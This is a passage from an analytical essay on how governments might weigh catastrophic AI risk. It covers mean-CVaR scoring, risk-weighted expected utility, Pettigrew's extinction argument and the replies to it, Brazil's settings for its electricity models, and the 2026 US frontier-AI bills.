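Unlike the agent, a government that decides once whether to develop advanced AI can calculate every option's CVaR directly, if it has a list of options and an estimated distribution for each. In the maze, it would pick the long route immediately. It would not suffer from blindness to success, and the theorem about escaping a flat tail would not apply, because that theorem concerns repeated sampling.

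The loss from caution does carry over to choosing from a list, where picking the left landing gives up the same 70 points as learning to land there. A flat tail also matters, but it causes the ties between options described earlier instead of making a search get stuck.

Something like blindness to success could return if the government has to develop its options through experience. For example, a regulator that studied only the worst 5% of AI deployments would learn which practices to ban but much less about what makes the other deployments safe and useful. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments tested institutions.

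CeSoR's gradual schedule would be a poor model for such a government. It starts with little risk aversion and lets the agent make serious mistakes while it learns. Early in training, the maze agents took the short route in about 70% of episodes, so they would have met the guard in roughly 56 of every 400 episodes. Those mistakes are harmless in a simulation, but humanity could not try again after going extinct.

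Making dangerous conditions more common carries over better to advanced AI, because developers can do this in simulations or contained tests. But they have to know which conditions to vary. The causes of an AI catastrophe are much harder to list than the conditions in the maze, where the researchers gave the algorithm two numbers to adjust, the chance of a guard and the average payment.

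## Is it reasonable to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability?

People who agree on how bad and how likely extinction is can still disagree about whether to give it more weight than its probability. The mean-CVaR score at λ = 0.5, for example, counts a 2% chance of extinction as 21%. Supporters of extra weight cite choices that seem sensible but that expected utility can't explain. Opponents point out that the same weight makes people reverse their choices for no good reason. The mean-CVaR score has a particularly awkward version of this problem that some other ways of adding weight avoid.

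### Choices that expected utility can't explain

Someone who maximizes expected utility can be cautious only by valuing each extra unit of a good less than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates what this leaves out with two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup equally but would risk a guaranteed cup only for a very good upside. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, and expected utility theory has to describe them in the same way.

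Expected utility theory also has trouble with small bets. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, however rich they were. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if this person maximizes expected utility, they must also turn down a coin flip that risks $1,000, however large the prize. Turning down the first bet seems normal, but it seems absurd to refuse an even chance at a billion dollars to avoid risking $1,000.

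The best-known difficulty is the Allais paradox, from 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires

0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million)

and the second requires

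u($1 million) > 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1 million) from both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first, so no utilities fit both preferences.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses to preferences that conflict with expected utility theory. One can reject the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears. Buchak rejects the theory. In her alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, a rational choice depends on utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk (Buchak 2017, *Precis of Risk and Rationality*).

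With the outcomes in order from worst to best, the formula is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, and P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as the second-worst. The calculation starts with u₁ and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well. The *risk function* r converts that probability into the weight. It never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

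If r(P) = P, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth 25, because the improvement of 100 is weighted by a quarter instead of a half. Any function that curves upward gives extra weight to the worse outcomes.

### Mean-CVaR as a special case

The mean-CVaR score is what Buchak's formula gives when

r(P) = (1 − λ)P + λ × max(0, P − (1 − α))/α

At α = 5% and λ = 0.5, this function rises with a slope of 0.5 until P reaches 95%, then with a slope of 10.5, which is the catastrophe multiplier k. The pure tail rule is also a special case, in which r stays at zero until P reaches 95%.

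Suppose a gamble has a 2% chance of a catastrophe worth −10 and a 98% chance of a benefit worth 1. The risk function gives r(0.98) = 0.49 + 0.30 = 0.79, so the score is −10 + 0.79 × 11 = −1.31. The mean is 0.78 and CVaR is −3.4, and their average is also −1.31. A planner who uses this score would refuse the gamble if the alternative were a sure 0.

The score also produces the usual answers to both Allais choices whenever $5 million is worth between 1.1 and 3.1 times as much as $1 million. Expected utility cannot produce both answers at any ratio.

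This makes the mean-CVaR score defensible within decision theory. But Buchak's theory permits many attitudes to risk, including risk neutrality, and it gives no reason to prefer a weight on outcomes that jumps at the 95% level over one that changes gradually.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Some arguments for caution apply when information is missing. Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that governments may need maximin, the rule that compares options only by their worst cases, when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. The clearest example of this lack of information is *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

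Both conditions matter. If officials know the probabilities, expected value can already justify eliminating a terrible outcome, even an unlikely one. If they don't know the probabilities but the worst case is mild, they have little reason to give up large benefits to avoid it. Sunstein's later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives AI as a possible example of a case where the probabilities are unknown. It calls maximin tempting in such cases but warns that it has serious problems.

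This argument differs from Buchak's and gives CVaR little direct support. CVaR can't be calculated without probabilities, and an argument about unknown probabilities doesn't show that a known 2% should count as 21%.

Giving bad outcomes extra weight may still make more sense for AI. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson says experts would readily admit that their estimates of extinction risk from AI are only guesses, and doubts that it is prudent to base decisions on the exact figures. Stefánsson describes a compromise for cases where people can at least agree on a range of probabilities. They calculate each option's expected utility for every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

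The gamble above has a positive mean as long as the chance of catastrophe is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the plausible range is 1% to 5%, the lowest mean is 0.45 and the planner accepts. If the range is 1% to 12%, the lowest mean is −0.32 and the planner refuses. The planner is therefore more cautious when the probability is less certain, which seems more sensible than multiplying every small risk by 10.5 however well people understand it.

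### No second try

Extinction is permanent, while a benefit that people decline today may still be available later. This is probably the most intuitive reason to treat the two differently, but much of the argument holds even if we give extinction no more weight than its probability.

Suppose the planner can delay the gamble until research shows for certain whether it would end in catastrophe. The planner then stops in the 2% of cases where it would, and in the other 98% receives a benefit that the delay has reduced from 1 to b. The expected value of waiting is 0.98b, and the expected value of going ahead now is 0.78. Waiting is therefore better on average as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than about a fifth.

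The planner only needs to include waiting among the options. Stefánsson similarly suggests postponing a decision until better evidence arrives, or choosing an option that leaves room to change course. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review of an earlier book by Sunstein, counts permanence as part of a harm's size. On that view, permanence again affects the value of an outcome rather than the weight it receives.

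The argument for waiting is weaker if research would reveal little, or if people would die before the benefits arrive. One traditional defense of expected utility is that people who follow it do better in the long run, because good and bad luck can even out over thousands of small decisions. The possibility of extinction undermines this defense, because no later decisions could make up for the loss. This removes one reason to maximize expected utility, but it doesn't show which rule to use instead.

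### The independence axiom

Expected utility theorists have a stronger defense in the *independence axiom*, the mixing requirement that Yaari replaced. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both carry the same added chance of the same third outcome. The reasoning is that the choice makes no difference if the third outcome happens, and the person faces the original choice if it doesn't.

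The mean-CVaR score breaks this axiom. Suppose there is now a 50% chance of the same catastrophe, worth −10, whatever the planner does. If it doesn't happen, the choice is between the same gamble and the same sure 0.

| Option | Mean | CVaR | Score at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.78 | −3.4 | −1.31 |
| Sure 0, with a 50% background risk | −5 | −10 | −7.5 |
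| Gamble, with a 50% background risk | −4.61 | −10 | −7.305 |

With the background risk, the tail consists entirely of catastrophe whether or not the planner takes the gamble, so the two CVaRs are equal. The planner therefore chooses by the mean and accepts the gamble that they refused without the background risk.

A planner would start accepting the gamble at a background risk of about 4.6%, well below 50%. One who used the 6.7% baseline risk from Ord's figures would accept it, while one who used the 2% from the March 2026 Metaculus figures would refuse it.

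The planner can also want to avoid information. Suppose they could find out for free, before choosing, whether the background catastrophe will happen. If they learned that it won't, they would refuse the gamble. Because they can foresee this, they score finding out first at −7.5 and accepting the gamble without finding out at −7.305. They would give up as much as 0.195 points to avoid finding out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rejection of free information among the standard worries about theories that drop independence. The most widely discussed worry is that people will make plans and then not want to carry them out, as would happen if this planner accepted the gamble and then learned that the catastrophe won't happen.

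Expected utility theorists would express caution through the values of outcomes instead. A planner who thinks a 2% risk is too high for this benefit can value the catastrophe at −50 instead of −10. The gamble then has a mean of −0.02, and the planner refuses it with or without the background risk. The curved utility in Jones's model works in a similar way.

They can also redescribe the Allais choices. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just getting nothing, because it brings regret. Critics reply that if a theorist can always redescribe outcomes, the theory no longer rules out any choices. Regret also does little to explain choices about extinction, since nobody would be left to feel it. A planner could instead hold that a catastrophe humanity brings on itself is worse than one it couldn't have prevented. The two catastrophes in the example would then differ,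 and accepting one gamble while refusing the other might not be inconsistent.

### Growing bolder because doom is likely

A 50% background risk of doom does not seem like a reason to be bolder. It halves the danger the gamble adds, from two percentage points to one, but it also halves the chance of getting the benefit, from 98% to 49%. If humanity survives the background risk, it has as much to lose from the gamble as before.

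The best reply is that giving bad outcomes extra weight is a way of valuing security. A planner might reasonably give up a good deal to guarantee that there will be no catastrophe, but refusing the gamble provides that guarantee only if there is no background risk. If the background risk is 50%, a catastrophe may happen anyway. Stefánsson notes that under expected utility, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 51% to 50% is worth as much as cutting it from 1% to zero, and asks whether that is right. Anyone who thinks the second cut is worth more has to accept that a percentage point of risk matters less when the total is already high, and therefore that it makes sense to be bolder when catastrophe is likely.

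This is a reasonable defense of caring about guarantees, but it doesn't fit the mean-CVaR score well. Every percentage point of risk below 5% counts equally in the score, although only removing the last one produces a guarantee. The extra weight also stops at 5%, a threshold with no special significance for anyone's security.

A smooth risk function can avoid the problem. Suppose r(P) = Pᵏ, where k is now a power that measures caution, and let s be the chance that the background catastrophe doesn't happen. The sure option scores −10 + 10sᵏ and the gamble scores −10 + 11(0.98s)ᵏ, so the gamble is better when 11 × 0.98ᵏ is greater than 10. This condition doesn't depend on s, so a planner with k above about 4.7 refuses the gamble at every level of background risk.

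But such a planner reverses its choice in other cases. At k = 5, the gamble alone scores −0.06, so the planner refuses it. If there is a 50% chance of getting the benefit whatever the planner does, the sure option scores 0.03 and the gamble 0.46, so the planner accepts the gamble. This reversal may be easier to defend, since people often take more risks when things are going well. Still, only a straight-line risk function, which gives expected utility, avoids every such reversal.

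This way of weighting the tail makes a person take more risk as catastrophe becomes likely. That is a reason to reject it, and a weaker reason to reject all extra weight on bad outcomes. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, find expected utility too restrictive, but they don't think Buchak's theory handles risk adequately either.

### Could caution favor extinction?

So far we have treated extinction as the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers what happens if something else is worse. The argument concerns *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to make sure that humanity has a long future and that life in it is good.

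Pettigrew assumes four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the long futures, 10 billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. The last column shows the weight each future gets under the risk function r(P) = P^1.5. Someone with this function values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at about 35, which Pettigrew considers moderately cautious.

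| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the cautious rule gives it only about a fifth as much weight. Suppose two charities can each change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The Happy Future Fund lowers it, which makes both the happy and the miserable future more likely, while the Quiet End Foundation raises it by working toward a painless end to humanity. The Happy Future Fund is far better by expected value, but the cautious rule ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

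Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to donate to such a foundation. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with longtermist values, or with judging actions only by their consequences. Pettigrew takes no position on which conclusion to draw.

The result depends on numbers that nobody can know. Recalculating with the same method shows that the ranking reverses if the miserable future has a probability of one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million. It also reverses if the happy future is worth three times as much, or if the power in the risk function is 1.3 instead of 1.5.

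A mean-CVaR score can also favor hastening extinction. With Pettigrew's figures and a 5% tail, it does so when λ is above about 0.85. With a 1% tail, λ need only be slightly above one-half.

Whether a tail rule favors or opposes a path therefore depends on what counts as the worst outcome. In the next example, extinction is worth −100, today's world 0, and a flourishing future 500.

| | Path A | Path B |
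| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of lasting misery | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of flourishing | 10% | 5% |
| CVaR if misery is worth −50 | −30 | −60 |
| CVaR if misery is worth −1,000 | −220 | −60 |

If lasting misery is less bad than extinction, path A is better under the tail rule. If it is ten times as bad, path B is better under that rule, even though it is three times as likely to end in extinction. Path A has the higher mean in both cases, at 48.5 in the first and 39 in the second, compared with 22 for path B. So someone who adopts a tail rule to prevent extinction needs to be confident that nothing much worse than extinction is likely enough to matter. As Bostrom's critics pointed out, a misaligned AI could produce an outcome much worse than extinction.

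### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that hastening extinction would be a poor way to prevent misery, even for someone very averse to risk. A planner could instead work directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in the chance of a miserable future, making happy or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

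Trying to cause extinction could also make misery more likely. People want children, so humanity is unlikely to end voluntarily. The realistic means of extinction are things like war, extreme climate change and dangerous AI, all of which could instead leave survivors in a worse world. This seems to be a decisive reason not to act on Pettigrew's conclusion. But it doesn't settle whether a peaceful extinction would be better if someone could bring it about, and that question is more troubling for anyone who accepts both the values and the weighting.

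Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which extra weight on bad outcomes undermines the argument for waiting. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(P) = P², letting civilization continue on one planet scores −2, so a planner would rather end it. Humanity can end itself now and let civilization continue on the other planet. Or it can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let it end civilization on the other planet too, before ending itself.

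Ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting might prevent a gamble the planner considers unacceptable. The mean-CVaR score at λ = 0.5 also favors ending now, with −30 against −40 for waiting. The chance of dystopia is well above 5% either way, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all dystopias in both cases, and waiting affects the score only by lowering the mean. This should trouble people who support extra weight because extinction allows no second try, since the weighting can count against keeping options open.

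Pettigrew also argues, more ambitiously, that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously when others could be harmed. The argument relies on a case where a climber leads seven others, all roped together, and can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. All eight agree on the odds and on how good the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that more cautious attitudes to risk deserve extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the case better. That duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

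Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to Pettigrew's method of applying one combined risk attitude to everyone's total welfare. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means applying them to each person's own prospects and then combining the results. The two methods can disagree even when everyone has the same attitude, and Pettigrew's can permit a choice that every affected person would reject. Mogensen's method is hard to apply to future generations, because someone who exists in only some possible futures has no well-defined prospect to evaluate. Mogensen concludes that respect for risk attitudes may be largely irrelevant to decisions about the distant future.

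Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justified to the people it affects, because evidence and moral theory can settle the probabilities and values. Mogensen doubts that people would feel respected by a planner who adopted their attitude to risk and then overruled what they all wanted.

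## How should the weight between benefits and tail be set?

Decision theory permits many tail weights, so λ has to be set another way, such as from people's own trade-offs or a safety target. Each method leaves something undetermined. Brazil's electricity planners have used a mean-CVaR score since 2013 and have changed its parameters four times. It makes sense, then, to check whether a decision depends on λ at all before arguing about its value.

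### Asking for trade-offs

The most direct method is to describe a risk p of a catastrophe worth −L and raise the benefit B until someone just accepts the gamble. The gamble then scores zero, the same as a safe baseline. If p is no larger than the tail level α, the answer gives the catastrophe multiplier:

k = B / [(B + L) × p]

Someone who accepts a 1% risk only when the benefit is as large as the loss has a k of 50. At a tail level α of 5%, k is at most 20, even when only the tail counts, so no tail weight λ can fit this person. A fit requires an α of 2% or less, and the right λ depends on which α we pick.

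| Tail level α | λ that fits the answer | Benefit the same person should require at a 10% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | none | – |
| 2% | 1 | no benefit is enough |
| 1.5% | 0.75 | 3.4 times the loss |
| 1% | 0.49 | 1.2 times the loss |

So one question can't settle α and λ separately, but the last column shows that a second question, about a larger risk, can help. Once the risk p is at least α, the score no longer depends on α, and λ = (q − p)/(1 − p), where q = B/(B + L). If this person needs a benefit of 3.4 times the loss to accept a 10% risk, λ is 0.75 and α must be 1.5%. If they need only 1.2 times the loss, λ is 0.49, but α could be anything up to 1%, and only a question about a smaller risk would narrow it down.

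A third question tests whether the person's choices follow a mean-CVaR score at all. If α is 1.5% and λ is 0.75, they should require a gain a third the size of the loss to accept a 0.5% risk of it. If they require a much larger or smaller gain, no values of α and λ fit all three answers.

I expect many people to fail this test, because few have stable views about gambles with extinction. Häggström expects most people to reject questions about such gambles outright. Even experts' forecasts can be unstable. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley mention a survey in which machine learning researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The answers also have to be about value rather than money, because someone who demands $10 million to accept a risk may dislike the risk or may just have little use for the last few million.

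### What people pay to avoid death

Economists can look at what people give up to avoid small risks of death instead of asking about gambles with extinction. Shulman and Thornley want governments to base catastrophe policy on this kind of cost-benefit analysis. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war into a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. At the value of a life that Jones used, removing that risk would be worth about $100,000 per person.

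Shulman and Thornley favor cost-benefit analysis partly for political reasons. An argument that rests on all the people who might live in the future would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis as a standard tool, and Shulman and Thornley argue that following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as following the argument about future people.

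Phillips-Robins defends the method even when the probabilities are guesses. People who say a risk can't be quantified still have to decide whether to go to a restaurant during an outbreak, and in doing so they judge the risk small enough to accept or too large. Phillips-Robins would have agencies add a written justification to any analysis that rests on uncertain estimates of very small chances of very large costs or benefits. An agency that used a tail weight could defend its λ there.

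But we can't infer λ from what people pay for safety. Suppose two people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The first values their life at $10 million and gives the risk no extra weight. The second values their life at $1 million and multiplies the risk by 10, which at a 5% tail level means a λ of 0.47. Both would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk, so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data on small risks. To avoid a 20% chance of death, the first would pay $2 million and the second about $580,000, but few people face such choices voluntarily.

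Comparing two collective risks would avoid this problem. In the first, 1% of people, chosen at random, are certain to die, and in the second, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Each person's own risk is the same in both, so the value they place on their own life cancels out, and k is what they would pay to avoid the second risk divided by what they would pay to avoid the first. If they would pay twice as much to avoid the second, k is 2 and λ is about 0.05. Even this ratio is ambiguous, because extinction also ends humanity's future. People may be paying extra to avoid that loss, which belongs in L, and not to avoid the concentration of deaths in one event.

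### Starting from a limit

Officials may find it easier to say what they won't tolerate than to name a weight. They can set a tail limit, find the best option that meets it, and calculate the limit's shadow price s, which is the average benefit given up per point of tail protection. The implied weight is s/(1 + s).

Officials can use these implied weights to compare policies. Suppose a limit on one AI program gives up 1.5 points of average benefit per point of protection, and a limit on another gives up 0.1. The implied tail weights are 0.6 and 0.09. Loosening the first limit by one point of protection and tightening the second by one point would gain 1.4 points of average benefit and leave the sum of the two tail scores unchanged. The two limits are therefore inconsistent unless officials have a reason to protect people more from the first program.

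The implied weight is only as reliable as the limit it comes from. The British regulator HSE reported that its upper limits rarely constrain decisions. A limit that doesn't constrain a decision has a shadow price of zero, which would imply a tail weight of zero, although HSE plainly cares about severe risks.

### How Brazil sets both numbers

Brazil gets much of its electricity from hydropower, so its planners must decide how much water to keep in reserve. Running gas and other thermal plants now costs money but saves water for a possible drought. Two computer models, NEWAVE and DECOMP, schedule the plants and help set short-term electricity prices. The models originally minimized expected cost. In persistently dry years, this could leave reservoirs too low and force operators to run expensive plants outside the normal cost order.

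The models now minimize a mean-CVaR score with costs in place of outcomes, according to *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), a report by CT PMO/PLD, the technical committee that studies the settings. A later CT PMO/PLD (2026) presentation lists the official values. The last column of the table is calculated from those values.

| In force from | α | λ | Multiplier k |
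| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| May 2017 | 50% | 40% | 1.40 |
| January 2020 | 50% | 35% | 1.35 |
| January 2023 | 25% | 35% | 2.05 |
| January 2025 | 15% | 40% | 3.27 |

The first pair came out of tests involving 60 specialists. According to the minutes, CPAMP's *Ata de Reunião* (2013), the government's modeling commission found it the best compromise between secure supply and cost, also taking computing time into account. Judged by k, it was the mildest of the three CVaR settings singled out in the minutes. In January 2020 the authorities lowered λ slightly and added minimum reservoir levels, a physical safeguard that works alongside CVaR.

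For 2023 they cut α from 50% to 25%. CPAMP (2022) explained that this gave more weight to the driest scenarios and brought the models' use of thermal plants into line with an official reservoir safety curve. According to the notes of a CPAMP (2022) workshop, the review began with a request to keep reservoirs structurally fuller while limiting the effect on electricity bills. Slides from the same workshop (CPAMP, 2022) include an industry comment that the commission changed α rather than λ because it thought this represented the system better.

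The 2025 change had a different cause. Miguel (2025) reports that the commission found a new version of NEWAVE, which was about to come into use, too tolerant of risk with the old pair. A presentation from Abraceel (2024), an association of electricity traders, gives the official recommendation of 15% and 40%, which was meant to make the new version about as cautious as the old one. The old version, which planners still use for long-term expansion, kept its 25% and 35%. The two pairs are therefore meant to express roughly the same attitude to risk, although the old pair multiplies the weight of the worst scenarios by 2.05 and the new pair by 3.27. Because the numbers depend on the model they were chosen for, nobody should copy them into a model of AI.

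By 2026 the committee had a formal procedure. It simulates a year of operation for each candidate pair, in scenarios that combine low or very low rainfall with full or depleted reservoirs. For each month, it uses the safety curve to find the thermal generation required at that reservoir level, then divides the thermal generation the model scheduled by that amount. A result of 100% means that the model schedules enough thermal generation without emergency orders. This is the limit method, with λ adjusted until the results meet a target.

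With α fixed at 15%, the smallest tested λ that met the target was 35%. But in a public consultation, 29 of 45 respondents wanted 30%, and 11 wanted to keep 40%. Critics of the existing 40% argued that it kept energy costs artificially high and hurt industry. Supporters of 35% put inflation in 2025 at 4.26% with λ at 40% and 4.15% with λ at 35%. Those who wanted to keep 40% replied that the simulations are known to be optimistic and that investors need stable rules.

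In June 2026 the power sector's monitoring committee kept 40% for 2027. It reasoned that the models now match actual operations better, that extra charges for emergency generation have fallen, and that stability would make the effects of earlier changes easier to see (CMSE, 2026). The year before, the committee had justified the same pair as the one with the lowest thermal costs among those at least about as cautious as the existing model (CMSE, *Ata da 308ª Reunião (Extraordinária)*, 2025). Both decisions therefore relied heavily on what the authorities were already doing.

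The energy company Comerc (2026) objected that the process leaves a decision with large economic effects to subjective judgment. It asked for a comparison of costs and benefits, and for definitions of "risk perception" and "level of risk aversion". The objection is fair, because the procedure shows which λ meets the safety curve but not whether the curve is worth what it costs.

Miguel compares α and λ to the interest rate that a central bank uses to control inflation, and notes that Brazil has to announce changes to its inflation target at least 36 months ahead. The comparison suggests having a legislature choose the target for AI and a technical agency adjust the weights to meet it. But a central bank sees inflation figures every month and Brazil's planners see how reservoirs behave every year, whereas an agency could not correct λ by observing repeated extinctions.

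### Choosing for other people

A government that sets λ for AI is taking risks with other people's lives, and those people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Buchak's theory allows many attitudes to risk, but she has argued that someone choosing for a person whose attitude they don't know should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a guide who doesn't know how a hiker feels about risk should take the safer trail, because the hiker would have a stronger complaint about a danger they would never have accepted than about a missed view.

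Under the default, the government would use the highest reasonable λ. The result depends on how much caution counts as reasonable, which the default leaves undefined. At a 5% tail level and a 2% risk of catastrophe, raising that λ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly doubles the benefit required. If even λ = 1 counts as reasonable, the default becomes the pure tail rule, and the most cautious people get a veto.

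The objections to Pettigrew's related argument apply here too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think consent is what matters. If so, the guide should ask the hikers, and a cautious guess is only a substitute for asking. Mogensen's objection counts against using any single λ for humanity's total, because people can be cautious about their own lives without having a view on how a planner should treat the worst 5% of futures for the species.

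The default also applies only when people's attitudes are unknown, and governments can ask people about their attitudes to AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which American voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll is evidence that many people want more caution than they are getting, though nobody could calculate a λ from it.

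### Who gains and who bears the tail

People with the same λ can still want different things because they have different amounts to gain. Bostrom points out that death is much closer for the elderly and the gravely ill. The next table extends his case in which AI either adds 20 years to everyone's life or kills everyone immediately. It treats the years people would live without AI as certain and uses a tail level of 5%.

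| Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Acceptable risk at λ = 0 | Acceptable risk at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 80% | 60% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 3.2% |
| 60 | 80 | 25% | 2.4% |

People who agree on λ, and so have the same attitude to risk, can still disagree about how much risk to accept. At λ = 0.5, someone with five years left to live would accept a 60% risk, while a young person would refuse anything above 2.4%.

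Bostrom also reports that *prioritarian* weighting, which gives more weight to benefits for worse-off people, makes the best launch date earlier. Tail weighting, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes, usually pushes toward caution. A government that wants to protect the vulnerable therefore has to decide whether it means to prioritize the worst-off people or the worst outcomes.

Income matters in a similar way. Poorer people accept more risk in Jones's model, which assumes that AI raises their incomes as fast as everyone else's. Suppose instead that a successful AI is worth 190 to half the population and 10 to the other half, with a 4% chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone. At λ = 0.5, the benefit has to be at least 72. The average benefit of 100 meets this threshold, but the second half's benefit of 10 falls far short. Transferring 63 from the first half to the second would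 make the gamble acceptable to both. Without a transfer, approving the gamble because the average is high enough would impose an unacceptable risk on the second half.

Future people can neither vote nor be compensated. Shulman and Thornley can mostly leave them out because spending on safety protects present and future people together. The two groups' interests diverge over whether to launch AI, because present people would get the cures and the longer lives. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only the living may be the most a democracy will accept, but it works less well for deciding whether to take a risk than for justifying efforts to reduce one.

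### Reporting a range

These disagreements matter only if the decision turns on them. Suppose one option beats another by D points on the mean but is T points worse on CVaR. It has the higher score as long as

λ < D / (D + T)

An analyst can report this break-even weight and let readers compare it with their own. The next table gives it for an AI path with a loss of 100 and a benefit of 50, compared with a safe baseline.

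| Chance of catastrophe | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.33 | accept at any λ | accept at any λ |
| 2% | 0.32 | 0.82 | accept at any λ |
| 4% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If the risk is 1% and the tail level is 5%, people can disagree completely about λ and still agree to go ahead. At a 4% risk, people who favor a λ of 0.3 and people who favor 0.5 will reach different decisions, and they can't use the range to determine who is right.

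A range for λ alone can also seem more reliable than it is, because the break-even weight depends on the tail level α and the estimate of the risk. At a 2% risk, for example, the break-even weight is 0.82 with one tail level and 0.32 with another. It is better to publish the whole table, along with the assumptions about benefits that moved the break-even weight from 0.035 in one version of Jones's model to about 0.96 in Bostrom's.

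Brazil's simulations show how a range can narrow a dispute. None of the tested pairs breached the safety curve in scenarios that began with well-filled reservoirs, so the safety dispute over λ concerned dry years that begin with low reservoirs.

### What the bills of 2026 weigh

American lawmakers proposed several rules for frontier AI in 2026, none of which is law yet. The clearest attempt to weigh benefits is in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It requires enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Independent organizations would assess developers against this standard, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's leaders. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that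 a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The most natural reading of "outweigh" is an expected-value test, with λ at zero, but the word doesn't specify a weight, and each assessor would propose its own metrics and methods for the government to approve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its benefit is a tenth of the loss from that catastrophe. An assessor using expected value would pass it, while one using a λ of 0.5 and a 5% tail would fail it. The definition also doesn't specify who has to receive the benefits, so gains to a developer's customers could offset a danger to everyone else. And because the benefits only have to be anticipated, a remote chance of an enormous gain could be enough for a model to pass unless assessors capped it.

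The same text would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. These would have to identify risk thresholds, describe how models are tested against them, and explain how the results determine whether to deploy a model or use it internally. The required contents concern risk and its control, while benefits are considered through the assessors' benchmark.

Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version has no binding federal safety standards. Of the two other bills they compare, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The other, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would set safety standards, let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and let a federal AI office make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".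 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues don't mention benefits as part of the test in either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act.

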